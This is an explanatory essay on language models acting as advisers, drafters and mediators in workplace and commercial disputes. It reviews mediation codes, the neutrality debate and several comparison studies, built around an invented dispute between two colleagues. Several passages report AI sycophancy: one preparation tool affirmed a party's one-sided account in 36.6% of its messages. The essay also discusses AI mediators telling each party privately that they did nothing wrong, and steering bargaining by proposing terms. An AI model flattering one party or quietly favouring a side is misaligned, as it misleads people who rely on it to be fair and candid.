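# AI systems as mediators in human conflicts: fairness, impartiality and one-sided framing

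## What mediation is and what AI systems do in it

In mediation, a third party helps the people in a dispute (the parties) reach their own agreement but has no power to impose one. Couples use it in divorces, businesses use it in contract disputes, and employers use it when two employees can no longer work together. Mediators have traditionally been people, often with special training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do parts of the work. Employees ask them how to answer a difficult colleague, managers use them to draft replies to complaints, and a company in New Hampshire sells a mediation service that can run from the parties' first accounts of the dispute to a signed settlement without a human mediator.

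A mediator manages the process while the parties decide the outcome, as Podro and Suff (2013) explain in *Mediation*, a guide for employers from Acas (the public body that advises on employment disputes in Great Britain) and the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development. Taking part is voluntary, and a workplace agreement is normally binding morally but not legally. The underlying principle is self-determination, the parties' right to decide freely whether to settle and on what terms. A judge, by contrast, decides who is right, and the losing side has to comply. An arbitrator does much the same in private, usually because the parties agreed beforehand to accept the decision, or award.

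The distinction between deciding a dispute and mediating it still applies when software does some of the work. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in Dispute Resolution* describes an "AI Arbitrator", available since 2025 for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. The system summarises each side's position, analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and makes final. The parties may correct the summaries, but they cannot reject the award just because they dislike it, whereas they could reject a proposal in mediation for that reason.

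### How a session runs

At Acas, mediation usually starts with a separate meeting for each party. The mediator explains what will happen, listens to that person's story and asks what they want from the process. Anyone can stop at that point. Those who continue attend a joint meeting, where they agree on how everyone will behave and then each describe the dispute without interruption. The mediator sums up where the accounts agree and where they differ. The discussion should then turn from the past to the future. The parties look for solutions, the mediator helps them check that these would work in practice, and they keep a written record of what each has agreed to do. Nobody else sees the agreement unless the parties consent.

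In a private session, the mediator talks with one party alone. Acas puts these sessions first, but a mediator can return to them later. Podro and Suff mention doing so when the talks have stalled or when the mediator suspects that one side is holding back something that would break the deadlock. If the parties refuse to sit in the same room, the mediator can relay each one's views to the other, which practitioners call shuttle mediation. All of this is confidential. Parties must not raise elsewhere what they learned only through the mediation, with exceptions for such things as a possibly unlawful act or a serious risk to health and safety.

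Mediators differ in how strongly they steer the parties toward a settlement. In the facilitative style, the most common one in the UK, the mediator asks questions that bring out what each party needs and helps them weigh their options. A facilitative mediator may offer an idea but does not recommend a solution. An evaluative mediator assesses the issues and suggests what a sensible settlement might contain. Transformative mediation, which Bush and Folger developed, focuses more on how the parties see themselves and each other. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, give its two aims as empowerment (a restored sense of agency) and recognition (acknowledging the other party's perspective). Mediators often mix these styles.

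### Four roles for an AI system

*Embracing the Inevitable*, an article in the journal *Colorado Lawyer*, divides the uses of AI in mediation into supporting the mediator and replacing the mediator. This leaves out what happens before a mediator gets involved, which is a large part of workplace conflict. A fuller list has four roles: advising one party, preparing a party for mediation, drafting for a human mediator or manager, and mediating between both parties. The same chatbot could fill all four roles, and what counts as good conduct would change with each.

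The most common role for AI systems in conflicts is probably advising one party. *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* (Dobson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,068 Australian employees, one in seven of whom take a work question to AI before asking a manager or colleague. Some of the advice ends up in formal complaints. *AI-assisted Workplace Grievances Surge* (The Global Recruiter, November 2026) reports a survey of UK human resources (HR) staff by the information company Brightmine. In 87% of organisations, they had seen more grievances written with AI in the past year, and 49% named relationships with a colleague among the most common subjects of grievances in general. Across Europe, nearly three-quarters of business leaders report an increase, according to *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise* (Colletta, 2026).

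Of the UK organisations that receive such grievances, 92% find them overly complex or exaggerated, and 82% see unrealistic expectations about the outcome. These are the views of the people who must answer the complaints, and some of the long, legally phrased grievances may come from employees who previously lacked the words to make one. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a chatbot receives only one side's account and helps present it as strongly as possible.

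An AI adviser, like a friend or a union representative, has no duty to be even-handed, and users can reasonably want it on their side. But both the user and the colleague they are complaining about need the adviser to point out when the user's case is weak, because no one else is in the conversation to correct the user's account.

Preparing a party for mediation is closer to the mediator's own work, and human mediators often skip it. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% in civil cases and 61% in family cases held no substantive talks with the parties before the session. Their system prepares the party in a short chat. One module, which runs on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, guides the party through building rapport, ranking the issues and then imagining how the other side sees them. Another estimates the party's priorities and mood. A third checks each reply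 before the party sees it and rejects those that merely validate. A fourth turns the conversation into a report for the human mediator, listing the party's interests, the emotional themes and the points to focus on.

The system has no information about what the other side wants. Bergen and Kraus chose this design because human mediators also prepare people one at a time, and the system can hold these conversations with every party at the same time. But a listener who hears only one side can easily start agreeing with it, and a party who has mostly heard agreement may enter the mediation less willing to compromise. In the first trial, 36.6% of the system's messages contained affirmation, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. New instructions then reduced the system's figure to 16.8%.

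The report to the mediator also raises a problem of consent. People say things in a private chat that they would not write to a stranger, so they need to know beforehand what the mediator will read. The mediator's first impression of a party also depends on what the program includes in the report. Some preparation tools avoid both problems by doing much less, such as the American Arbitration Association's chatbot, which answers mediation participants' questions about rules and procedures.

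A drafter assists the person handling the dispute. Lagonsin (2026), in *Reso launches AI dispute platform for New Zealand HR*, describes a product that a Wellington company launched in September 2026 for HR and management teams. It assesses a workplace dispute and suggests responses and next steps. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports that professional mediators also mostly use AI as an assistant. The team behind one product for mediators, NextLevel, concluded that chatbots should not make any decisions in a mediation.

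The Harvard article also describes how the mediator Myer Sankary used ChatGPT in a dispute between a landlord asking for $550,000 and a guarantor who would pay no more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it suggested $275,000, exactly half the landlord's demand. He then devised a tactic for using the number, and would have been responsible had it gone wrong. He kept the number secret and asked both sides whether they would accept it, unseen, if they failed to settle. They agreed, then resumed bargaining, apparently because they did not want a chatbot to decide for them, and settled at $270,000.

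Responsibility is harder to place in an ordinary office. A manager who sends a message drafted by AI is responsible for it but may have only skimmed it, and the recipients may not know that a program wrote it. The program has only what the manager typed in. Mason's Brightmine commentary, *Breaking the AI loop in grievances*, describes an employee who needs AI to write a grievance and an HR department that needs AI to understand it and draft the answer. Mason suggests that in such a case the organisation's grievance process may be at fault.

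An AI system can also talk to both parties directly. One example is Adri, made by the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai, which released the second version in January 2026. According to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), each party chats with Adri separately, at any time, and then corrects Adri's summary of their account. The parties exchange these summaries, and Adri makes the first settlement proposal. Each party votes on it and can explain the vote in confidence, so the other party sees only the vote. There can be up to 15 proposals over seven days, and the parties can also make each other direct offers. The base price is $299. Renee Jackson, the founder, thinks the system best suits two-party disputes under $25,000, including many between employers and employees.

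Much of this follows the order of an Acas session, with separate accounts first and terms later. The proposals are different, because a facilitative mediator would not recommend terms, let alone open with them. Jackson's reason for them is that they stop the parties sparring over who has to make the first offer. That is reasonable, but the first version of a settlement then comes from the system, and any bias in it shapes the bargaining from the start.

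Adri also rewrites what people say. If a party drafts an offer in anger, Adri removes the hostile language and keeps the factual content. This probably does no harm in a dispute over an invoice. But if the two people share an office, the anger may be part of what the other person needs to hear about, and Podro and Suff list exploring feelings as one of the purposes of mediation.

When a mediation provider runs the case, its mediators or administrators can see the confidential feedback and the detailed answers from the first chat on a dashboard. LawNext reports that the platform makes clear to users what the other party will see. If an employer had access to that dashboard, its staff would need an equally clear warning about what the employer could see.

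*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model mediated a simulated dispute between a buyer and a seller as it unfolded. The model had access to the priorities each party had set and chose after every message whether to intervene.

Any system that addresses both parties takes on a duty of impartiality, which means freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice in both conduct and attitude, though how much this demands is disputed. An adviser is expected to take one party's side, but a mediator that does so misleads at least one person who relied on it to be fair. That person may never find out, because each party sees only part of the system's exchanges with the other. Jackson says that Dyspute.ai trained Adri to prevent bias and instructed it to ignore demographic and socioeconomic information. The instruction is sensible,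 but only a test could show whether it works.

### An invented dispute

An invented dispute between two colleagues, Priya and Tom, illustrates how the roles overlap in practice. Priya sent a set of figures at 6 p.m. Tom had expected them at noon, but the two disagree about whether they had ever agreed on that time. Tom wrote to the client that "we are waiting for Priya" and copied in their manager. The manager now asks an AI system to write to both colleagues.

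The dispute is small, and the usual advice would be to try to sort it out informally. Acas' *What mediation is and how it can help* lists communication problems among the disputes that mediation can resolve, and says that people generally do not use it for conduct issues. Whether this dispute is about communication or conduct depends partly on whether the manager describes it as a misunderstanding about a deadline, which is a communication problem, or as someone naming a colleague to a client as the cause of a delay, which could look like a question of conduct.

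The manager understandably wants help. In a survey reported by The Global Recruiter, only 36% of HR professionals said they believe that line managers have the skills to handle grievances informally. The AI system in this case is a drafter, since the manager will read the message before sending it. But the message goes to both parties, who will look for the same things in it as in a mediator's words. In that sense the system is also an AI mediator, a term that covers any AI system that addresses both parties or writes what a human mediator or manager sends them.

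The AI system starts with much less than a mediator would have. The manager already has Tom's version in writing, from the copied email, while Priya may not have given hers to anyone. Neither has agreed to mediation. The manager has authority over both, and Podro and Suff note that even in-house mediators in smaller companies have difficulty coming across as impartial. The wording of a message could also settle the disputed point by accident, since calling the figures "late" would imply that noon was the deadline.

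The manager's request raises three questions. Can a message to both Priya and Tom avoid assigning blame, the judgement that one of them did something wrong and is answerable for it? How would anyone tell whether it had, when the two may read the same sentence differently? And how will it affect two colleagues who have to meet the next deadline together?

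## Choosing a standard: neutrality, impartiality or fairness

A manager who asks an AI system to write to Priya and Tom will probably ask for something "neutral" or "fair". Mediators have argued for more than forty years about what those words require of them, and the answer affects what the message should contain. Impartiality means treating people without favouritism or bias. Neutrality is a wider claim that the mediator has no stake in the outcome of the dispute and no influence on it. A mediator could meet both standards and still help two people sign an unjust agreement, so some writers also ask for a fair outcome.

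### What the codes require

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) require mediators to decline any case they cannot handle impartially, and to withdraw if they can no longer be impartial partway through. Mediators must also avoid conduct that looks partial, even if it isn't. The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, though their sponsors warn that others might treat them as a standard of care.

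The rule against prejudice covers a person's background, their beliefs and how well they perform in the mediation. Performance matters for a system that works from text. If Tom writes clear, confident paragraphs and Priya writes three hurried lines, a draft that follows Tom's version because it reads better would be partial under the code.

The manager would also need to consider conflicts of interest. Under the code, one can arise from any relationship with a participant that reasonably raises a question about impartiality. The mediator must disclose the conflict and may then continue if everyone agrees, unless it could reasonably seem to undermine the mediation's integrity. Priya and Tom already know that their manager has authority over them, but they may not know that the manager has so far read only Tom's account or that an AI system drafted the message.

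Newer codes keep this core and add to it. The New York State Unified Court System's *Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which apply to mediation programmes in the state's trial courts, use the same definition of impartiality but require the mediator to withdraw if the mediator "or any party" determines that the mediator cannot be impartial. This rule adds little risk of abuse, because a party who wants to stop can usually leave a mediation anyway. Under the New York code, mediators should also learn about and manage their unconscious biases, and they must stay neutral on settlement terms, a duty that the 2005 code does not state.

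The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) change the definition of impartiality to include a commitment to assist all participants. When only one party has a lawyer present, the mediator should consider the difference in power and may bring in support or pause or end the session. The mediator should also consider stopping if the parties are about to sign an agreement that the mediator reasonably believes is unconscionable or unsafe.

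Only the last of the three codes mentions AI. It lists AI and large language models among the technologies that a human family mediator might use, and says that mediators should obtain the parties' informed consent, understand the tools' limits and evaluate them regularly. None of the three has rules for an AI system that mediates on its own, or for a manager who sends an AI draft to two employees. The 2005 code addresses "persons mediating", and its central remedy, withdrawal, depends on someone who can notice a problem and leave. An AI drafter could do something similar by telling the manager that one person's email doesn't give it enough to write from, but only if its makers or users had set it up to do so.

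### Who answers for the outcome

Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, argued that mediators in disputes over dams, power stations and water supplies needed to do more than act impartially. He observed that people judged labour mediators only by whether both sides liked the agreement and whether it held. In an environmental dispute, an agreement that satisfied both parties could still leave a city short of water or harm people who were not represented in the negotiations. He therefore argued that mediators should accept responsibility for protecting those people, for making agreements as fair and stable as possible, and for the precedents that the agreements set.

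This responsibility permits unequal treatment. Susskind thought that a mediator might have to build up one party's ability to negotiate, and should probably refuse a dispute in which power was so unequal that a mutually acceptable agreement was unlikely. He accepted that mediators who intervened in this way could lose the appearance of neutrality. He also wanted mediators to be accountable, meaning that the people affected could effectively chastise, sue or fire them.

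Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that someone who takes on these duties is no longer a mediator. His practical argument is that parties trust a neutral mediator with things they hide from each other, such as their real priorities or the divisions on their own side, because the mediator has no result to push. If the mediator prefers a result, the parties have to calculate what to reveal, and they may start to wonder whether the agenda, or even the timing of the meetings, serves that preference.

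Stulberg also argued that even if a mediator could identify the best outcome, nobody has authorised the mediator to block a different one that the parties accept. He thought Susskind's proposal would let philosopher-kings into the affairs of ordinary citizens.

Stulberg still expects the mediator to take an active role. Suppose that a union and an employer agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. The mediator should press them on whether it is lawful, whether the people they represent would accept it and whether it serves their own interests. If they persist, the mediator can withdraw, though Stulberg regards withdrawing as the act of a moral agent rather than part of the job. Susskind's mediator might well act the same way here. The two differ more over legal agreements that both sides accept but that mostly favour the stronger side.

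Applying Susskind's article to an office takes some care, because he contrasted environmental disputes with labour negotiations, which have two known sides, each with a representative. Those sides will face each other again in a few years, which makes it easier to hold each other to a bargain. Priya and Tom will also keep dealing with each other, but neither has a representative. Susskind later widened his argument on a panel that revisited the debate (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012, *Core Values of Dispute Resolution*), where he suggested that mediators in every case should attend to whether the parties can pursue their interests effectively and whether someone is missing. Stulberg said on the same panel that his neutrality concerned the outcome and not the process, which leaves room to help a weaker party take part.

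Stulberg also came to think that impartiality alone is too weak a standard. In *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, Stulberg (2012) imagines a tenant who withholds rent because the landlord painted the walls white instead of the promised dark blue. A mediator tells the tenant that the law requires payment and moves straight to a payment plan. This mediator is impartial, since any tenant in the same position would be told the same thing. But the mediator has also chosen the outcome and ruled out alternatives, such as letting the tenant repaint the flat and waiving the arrears. Stulberg regrets that the 2005 code requires impartiality but not neutrality. New York's rule on settlement terms provides much of what he wanted.

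Another of his examples resembles the situation of Priya and Tom's manager. Two psychology lecturers who dislike each other both want to teach the same popular course. The head of department calls them in, announces that they will alternate, gets a grudging yes from each and reports a successful mediation. Stulberg sees no great harm in calling this a limited version of mediating. The head wanted to end the quarrel, which is a legitimate aim in an organisation but is different from wanting a just process. A manager who asks an AI for a "neutral" message may also just want the quarrel to end, and should probably be honest about that.

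### Whether anyone can be neutral

Both sides of this debate assume that a mediator could stay neutral if asked to. In *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) studied what happens when mediators try, recording more than 30 sessions in community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts and interviewing 15 mediators. The mediators said they needed some standard of fairness but could not say what it was.

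In a companion article with a third author, Millen, the two researchers described neutrality as a combination of impartiality and equidistance. Equidistance means helping each party equally to express their side. But a mediator who helps one person make a case is temporarily working for that person. Staying detached avoids this, but then whoever tells the better story keeps the advantage.

The recordings suggest that whoever speaks first often has the advantage. In 24 of 30 cases, the second speaker only denied or refuted the first speaker's story. Cobb and Rifkin concluded that, if their data were reliable, one person in a session often fails to establish their own legitimacy. The first story then sets the moral terms for the second. If Tom starts with a missed deadline, Priya's "I wasn't late" is still an answer about lateness, and the email to the client becomes a side issue. If Priya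 starts with the email, Tom has to defend himself.

The count cannot show that order alone causes this. The first speaker may be the one who brought the complaint, and the other person might deny the accusation even if they spoke first. Still, the count gives the manager reason to be careful, since the manager has Tom's story in writing and will give it to the AI system first.

Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, objected that the paradox comes from the definition of neutrality, which has to include impartiality but not equidistance. If that is right, a mediator can help one party more than the other and still be neutral, as long as the reason is not favouritism. This is persuasive as a point about the concept, but it does not help the second speaker, who has to answer the first speaker's story however neutrality is defined.

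Bias that mediators do not notice is a separate problem. Carol Izumi argued in *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality* (2010) that mediators can sincerely believe they are neutral while unconscious associations about race or other characteristics affect how they treat people. New York's duty to manage implicit bias responds to the same concern. With an AI system, the manager can at least test for such bias by changing the names and running the same dispute again.

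Mayer (2012), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality*, separates neutrality into structure (whether the mediator has ties to a party or benefits from a particular result), behaviour, emotion, perception and intention. Mayer thinks mediators can really promise only the intention to be even-handed. Everything they do affects the parties, often differently. For example, stopping one person from dominating helps the other, while staying out of it may help the person who was already stronger.

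Much of this also applies to AI systems. The employer pays for the system and the manager writes its instructions, so it has structural ties to them from the start. Mayer also describes mediators who notice that they like one party and overcompensate, to that party's disadvantage. An instruction to "be balanced" could similarly lead the system to attribute a fault to Priya to match one in Tom, whether or not the facts support it.

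Mayer shows that a mediator cannot avoid influencing the outcome, but this does less damage to Stulberg's position than it first appears to, because Stulberg never claimed otherwise. His mediator orders the agenda, questions demands and tells people when the other side will not give way. Stulberg rules out a commitment to a particular result, which a mediator can come much closer to avoiding. By this standard, an AI drafter would be described as a system that "takes no position on what you should agree" rather than as "neutral", which is a broader claim. The parties may also understand "neutral" differently from Stulberg. *Neutrality in 2020*, a later reply to his 1981 article, questions whether even practising mediators share his understanding.

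Other writers would replace the standard. Mayer asks mediators to be open about their role and intentions, and to judge their work by whether it helps people deal with conflict constructively. In *Mediator Neutrality* (2007), Hilary Astor proposed that mediators aim to maximise the parties' control over their dispute. This ties the standard to self-determination and can justify extra help for a party who starts with less control.

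Multipartiality is a method for working with the tension between impartiality and equidistance. The mediator actively supports each party in turn, helping them make their case as well as it can be made. The 2025 family code's commitment to assist everyone is close to this. For a language model, the risk is that support becomes agreement. A system that helps Priya explain why the email hurt, and then helps Tom explain why he sent it, is being multipartial. Telling each of them privately that they did nothing wrong would be moral sycophancy, and they would find out if they compared messages.

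### Priya and Tom as equals

In the invented dispute, the two are colleagues of equal rank. Under any of these standards, the AI system could start the manager's message with the same few facts:

> Priya sent the figures at 6 p.m. Tom had expected them at noon, and you may each remember differently whether you had agreed on that time. Tom wrote to the client that "we are waiting for Priya".

Under Stulberg's neutrality, the draft would continue with an open question, such as "What would each of you like to happen now?", and would not suggest terms. It would also never call one side's proposal reasonable or fair, another of Stulberg's rules. It could still reword a demand as a proposal. In his example, a man demands that the "young hoodlum" next door keep his stereo off from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the mediator turns this into a proposal that the young man may play it from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m.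 Similarly, Tom's "she has to stop being late" could become a proposal that the two confirm delivery times in advance.

Impartiality alone would allow the draft to add a rule: "From now on, please confirm deadlines in writing, and do not name a colleague to a client as the reason for a delay." The rule applies to both of them, and the manager is entitled to make it. But only Tom has done what the second half forbids, so he will take it as a judgment against him. Like the mediator in the rent case, the manager would be treating people alike while deciding the outcome. If the manager wants this rule, issuing it as an instruction, separately from any invitation to talk, would be clearer.

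A multipartial draft would include a different question for each of them. Priya's might be "What has the email to the client meant for you?" and Tom's might be "What was the client asking you for while you waited?" Each question lets one person explain something the other may not have considered. Both questions should appear in the same message, so that neither person suspects the other received a friendlier one.

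Susskind's standard would also require considering people other than Priya and Tom. The client still has an email that points to Priya, and the rest of the team may infer from the outcome how the manager treats missed deadlines. The draft might therefore add, "Should one of us write to the client again?" The question is useful, but it adds an agenda item that Priya is likely to welcome more than Tom.

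For colleagues of equal rank, these differences are fairly small. A manager could satisfy most of the writers above by combining the shared facts with the two multipartial questions and leaving the terms open.

### When Tom is Priya's manager

Now suppose that Tom manages Priya, that the person asking for the AI's help is Tom's boss, and that the other facts stay the same. A manager can usually set a deadline without agreement, so the disputed question becomes whether Tom told Priya about the noon deadline. A draft that still described the question as whether they "agreed" would understate his authority. The email to the client would also look more serious to Priya, because Tom wrote it and he assesses her work.

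A mediator who treated Tom and Priya equally would send them the same invitation: "Please each reply to everyone with your account by Friday." A simple check for bias would find nothing wrong with it. But replying is much riskier for Priya. Tom risks some embarrassment, while Priya has to contradict, in writing, the person who may decide her next pay rise. She might well apologise for missing a deadline she never heard of. Equal treatment would then leave the mediator with one honest account and one cautious one.

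Fair treatment would aim to give both of them a real chance to speak, which may take different arrangements. The boss could offer each a private session first and tell Priya who will see what she says. She could also have the option of bringing someone with her, or of asking for a person outside the reporting line to handle the matter. The draft to her might read:

> You can tell me your side privately first. I will not pass it on to Tom unless you agree. You can also say no to this process.

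The boss must be able to keep these promises, and an AI system should not add its own, such as a guarantee that nothing will affect Priya's appraisal. Tom should get the same offer of a private conversation, since he may find it hard to admit in front of someone he manages that he never mentioned noon. If Priya cannot safely refuse or disagree, the dispute may be unsuitable for mediation.

Giving Priya extra help to speak would treat Tom as the wrongdoer because of his rank only if it also gave her account extra weight. Tom may have told her about noon twice, and a fair process should be just as able to bring that out. Similarly, under the 2005 code, a mediator must be impartial but should also look for accommodations when a party has difficulty taking part. Stulberg could accept such help too, because his neutrality concerns the outcome.

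The standards diverge again once someone proposes terms. If Priya offers to send all future figures by noon and report to Tom every morning, while Tom offers nothing, Stulberg's mediator would ask her privately whether she can keep this up and whether it serves her interests, and respect her answer. Susskind's might refuse to help with the agreement because Tom, the powerful party, simply held out for what he wanted. The family code would not settle whether the mediator should help, because daily reports to a manager are hardly unconscionable.

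This is a hard choice for a human mediator, but Stulberg's argument is stronger when the mediator is an AI system, because his question about authority becomes harder to answer. A model's standard for a fair workplace settlement comes from its training and instructions, neither of which Priya and Tom chose. They also lack the power to chastise, sue or fire it, which Susskind expected in return for giving mediators a wider responsibility. The system can still point out to Tom's boss that only one party is making promises, provided that it relies only on the proposed terms and not on anything Priya said in private. The boss, who can change Priya's reporting duties and has to answer for the decision, should then decide whether to accept the deal.

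## How AI mediators have performed against people

Since 2024, researchers have compared language models with human mediators several times, and the models have usually done better. But the human mediators were mostly amateurs, and the researchers mostly measured how good a message looked or how a dispute ended. Few checked whether the mediator treated both sides alike.

### Rating single messages

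In an early comparison, *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 short disputes, each made up of four messages between two people. One dispute was about noisy dogs and another about a refused laptop repair. For each dispute, one co-author chose up to three kinds of intervention from a Canadian government list of 13, such as narrowing the issues or suggesting a break, and wrote a message to the parties. GPT-4o also chose from the list, but it wrote its message using the human's choices so that both messages had the same purpose.

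Evaluators compared GPT-4o's results with the human ones without knowing which came from the model. They rated GPT-4o's choice of interventions as equal or better in 62% of cases, and its message as equal or better in 84%. They also compared the messages on several criteria, including "neutrality and impartiality", and on each one GPT-4o did at least as well as the human in 80% to 96% of cases.

The human mediators did worse partly because they misunderstood the disputes more often and proposed very specific solutions or even said who was at fault. In one dispute, A asked B to delete A's picture from social media, and B refused and made fun of A. The human mediator told B to delete it because keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a picture they would both find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, understandably, since mediators do not normally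 issue legal rulings. But GPT-4o never mentioned consent, which was probably what A cared about most. An outsider may find a message impartial because it leaves out the point one side most needs acknowledged.

The impartiality score has other weaknesses. The parties were invented, so the score reflects only an evaluator's opinion of two messages. Nobody tested whether GPT-4o would have written the same messages with the roles reversed. None of the writers or evaluators had mediation experience or spoke English as a first language, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the model. The study is good evidence that a 2024 model could read a short quarrel and answer it calmly, but much weaker evidence that the model was fair.

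### From watching disputes to mediating them

Several later studies use a simulated dispute from a collection called KODIS. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a negative review of the other, and they have to agree on the refund, what happens to the reviews and any apologies. Participants argue by text and can earn a bonus, so they have some reason to care about the result.

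Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, had GPT-4 read 1,782 of these disputes and rate the need for a mediator from one to ten after each exchange. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.16 in those that the parties settled. The researchers then showed 106 online workers an intervention by GPT-4 and one by an untrained person, and 71 preferred GPT-4's. The disputes were already over, so neither intervention could affect how they ended. This comparison extended the researchers' earlier paper, *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (2025).

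In a further study, untrained people mediated 98 live disputes, and GPT-4o indicated afterwards when it would have stepped in. Disputes ended in impasse 11% of the time when the human's timing was more like GPT-4o's and 29% of the time when it was less similar. This relationship was not statistically significant (p = .08), and it may reflect how calm the disputes were rather than good timing by GPT-4o. Calm disputes are easier to settle, and if neither mediator sees a reason to intervene, their timing matches perfectly. Agreement between the two on the reasons for intervening did significantly predict fewer impasses, though no AI system mediated any of these disputes.

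Hale and Gratch compared AI and human mediators in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They recruited 164 people to play the seller, while GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each seller had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The human mediators were online workers who received almost the same instructions as the AI and earned a bonus only if the parties reached an agreement. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini rated the need for mediation after every message, and GPT-5 wrote an intervention if the rating was above seven out of ten.

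| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Interventions per dispute | Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 (47%) | 7.1 | 38% |
| Novice human | 50 | 29 (58%) | 6.2 | 7% |
| None | 59 | 32 (54%) | – | – |

The AI group had the fewest impasses, but chance could easily produce differences of this size (p = .53). There was clearer evidence that sellers expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI mediator intervened. GPT-4.1 rated these emotions just before and just after each intervention on a scale from zero to one, and the average fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI mediator. It did not fall significantly with human mediators, or without a mediator at the points where GPT-5 mini would have intervened. The drop was therefore probably due to the AI's messages and not just the passing of time.

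How much the sellers calmed down is less certain. When people rated a sample of the same messages, their ratings agreed moderately with GPT-4.1's on anger (a correlation of .58) but hardly at all on sadness (.10) or fear (.03). Fear contributed about as much as anger to the difference between the groups. The sellers' wording clearly changed in some way, but sellers can also write less angry messages because they have given up arguing.

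Hale and Gratch also tested whether the AI helped the parties find deals that were good for both. Such deals are easiest to find when the parties want different things. If the buyer mainly wants a refund and the seller mainly wants the bad review removed, each can give way on what matters less to them. Each seller had divided 100 points among the issues by priority, and the buyer had a fixed set of points. The researchers measured the potential for a trade as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets. This measure is zero if both parties have the same priorities and one if they care about entirely different issues. They then scored each deal by how much it gave each party of what that party valued, counting a walkaway as zero.

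As this potential rose, sellers gained more from having an AI mediator rather than a human one (p = .04). The same result for the two parties' combined scores narrowly missed significance (p = .056), and the result for buyers was weaker (p = .16). The researchers did not test whether the sellers' and buyers' results differed from each other, so the figures do not show either that the AI favoured sellers or that it served both sides equally well.

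The biggest limitation of Hale and Gratch's study is that only one of the two parties was a person. The buyer, the mediator and the emotion rater were all OpenAI models, and an OpenAI mediator may handle an OpenAI buyer more easily than an angry human customer. The parties were also strangers who did not expect to deal with each other again. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that a comparison with novices gives little evidence about trained mediators, and they did not test impartiality towards the two sides.

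### Proposing terms

The difference in trade-offs was partly stylistic. A typical human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise, while the AI proposed specific packages. In one, the buyer would apologise while the seller took down or updated a review and gave 20% store credit. In the other, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage. Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may be evaluative mediators by default, but they had asked the model for deals that benefited both sides, which encourages it to make proposals.

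Suggesting terms does not in itself violate the parties' self-determination. The AI phrased its proposed packages as questions, and almost half of the disputes it mediated ended with someone walking away. But such frequent suggestions shape the bargaining, as Adri's opening proposals did. The store credit, for example, was not one of the issues the parties had to settle. Hale and colleagues warn that people can rely too heavily on AI, and that a mediator should not have so much influence that the parties defer to it. Hale and Gratch report no measure of how free the sellers felt to refuse.

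The mediators in this trial also knew each side's priorities from the start. A workplace mediator would have to learn them by talking to the parties, often in confidence. A proposal that fits one party's private priorities can reveal them to the other.

The researchers told the AI to be "neutral" and to guide the parties towards a "voluntary agreement", but it still regularly proposed terms. In the invented dispute, a similar system might suggest that Priya send her figures by noon in future and that Tom apologise for his email. These terms look balanced but accept Tom's version of the deadline. A manager who wants Priya and Tom to find their own terms should tell the system not to suggest any.

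### Simulated people and automatic judges

Live trials are slow and expensive, so other researchers have language models play the parties, judge the results or both. This lets them test many more situations, but the findings depend on how closely the models behave like people.

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, each with several parties and issues. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, and GPT-4.1 estimated how far they agreed after each turn. The researchers calculated the gain in consensus as the average agreement over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. When the parties competed hard, the gain was 6.83% without a mediator, 7.01% with a generic AI mediator, and 10.65% with a mediator that looked for specific problems, such as anger or misunderstanding, and compared three strategies before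 speaking.

When the simulated parties avoided contentious topics, however, both mediators did worse than no mediator, with gains of 13.25% and 14.31% compared with 17.49%. Liu and colleagues think frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. If people behave similarly, a manager could make things worse by intervening while two colleagues are settling a quarrel by starting with the easy issues.

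Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.01) between GPT-4.1's rating of an intervention and whether agreement then grew faster. One possible reason is that good mediation sometimes brings a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowers agreement for a while. This result is a reason for caution about studies like Tan's, in which people rate a message without seeing what happens next. In Liu's study, human checkers agreed with the direction of the consensus measure in 91% of comparisons, so the measure is probably more than noise. The study included no human mediators.

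*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 737 real hostile discussions from Reddit. Each model assessed the discussions and wrote a calming message for each one. A model judge scored the messages using principles that other models had drafted and people had checked, and the average scores were about eight out of ten. The researchers also had a model continue the quarrels after an intervention, and the simulated users became less abusive but hardly less argumentative.

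This study compared the models with people only on style, and the human messages came from a different set of conversations. The models wrote longer messages that were harder to read and asked fewer questions. They also used "you" less often, which Li and colleagues interpret as a more neutral stance. Avoiding "you" may well make a message less confrontational, but it does not make it impartial. For example, "The figures arrived late" still blames Priya.

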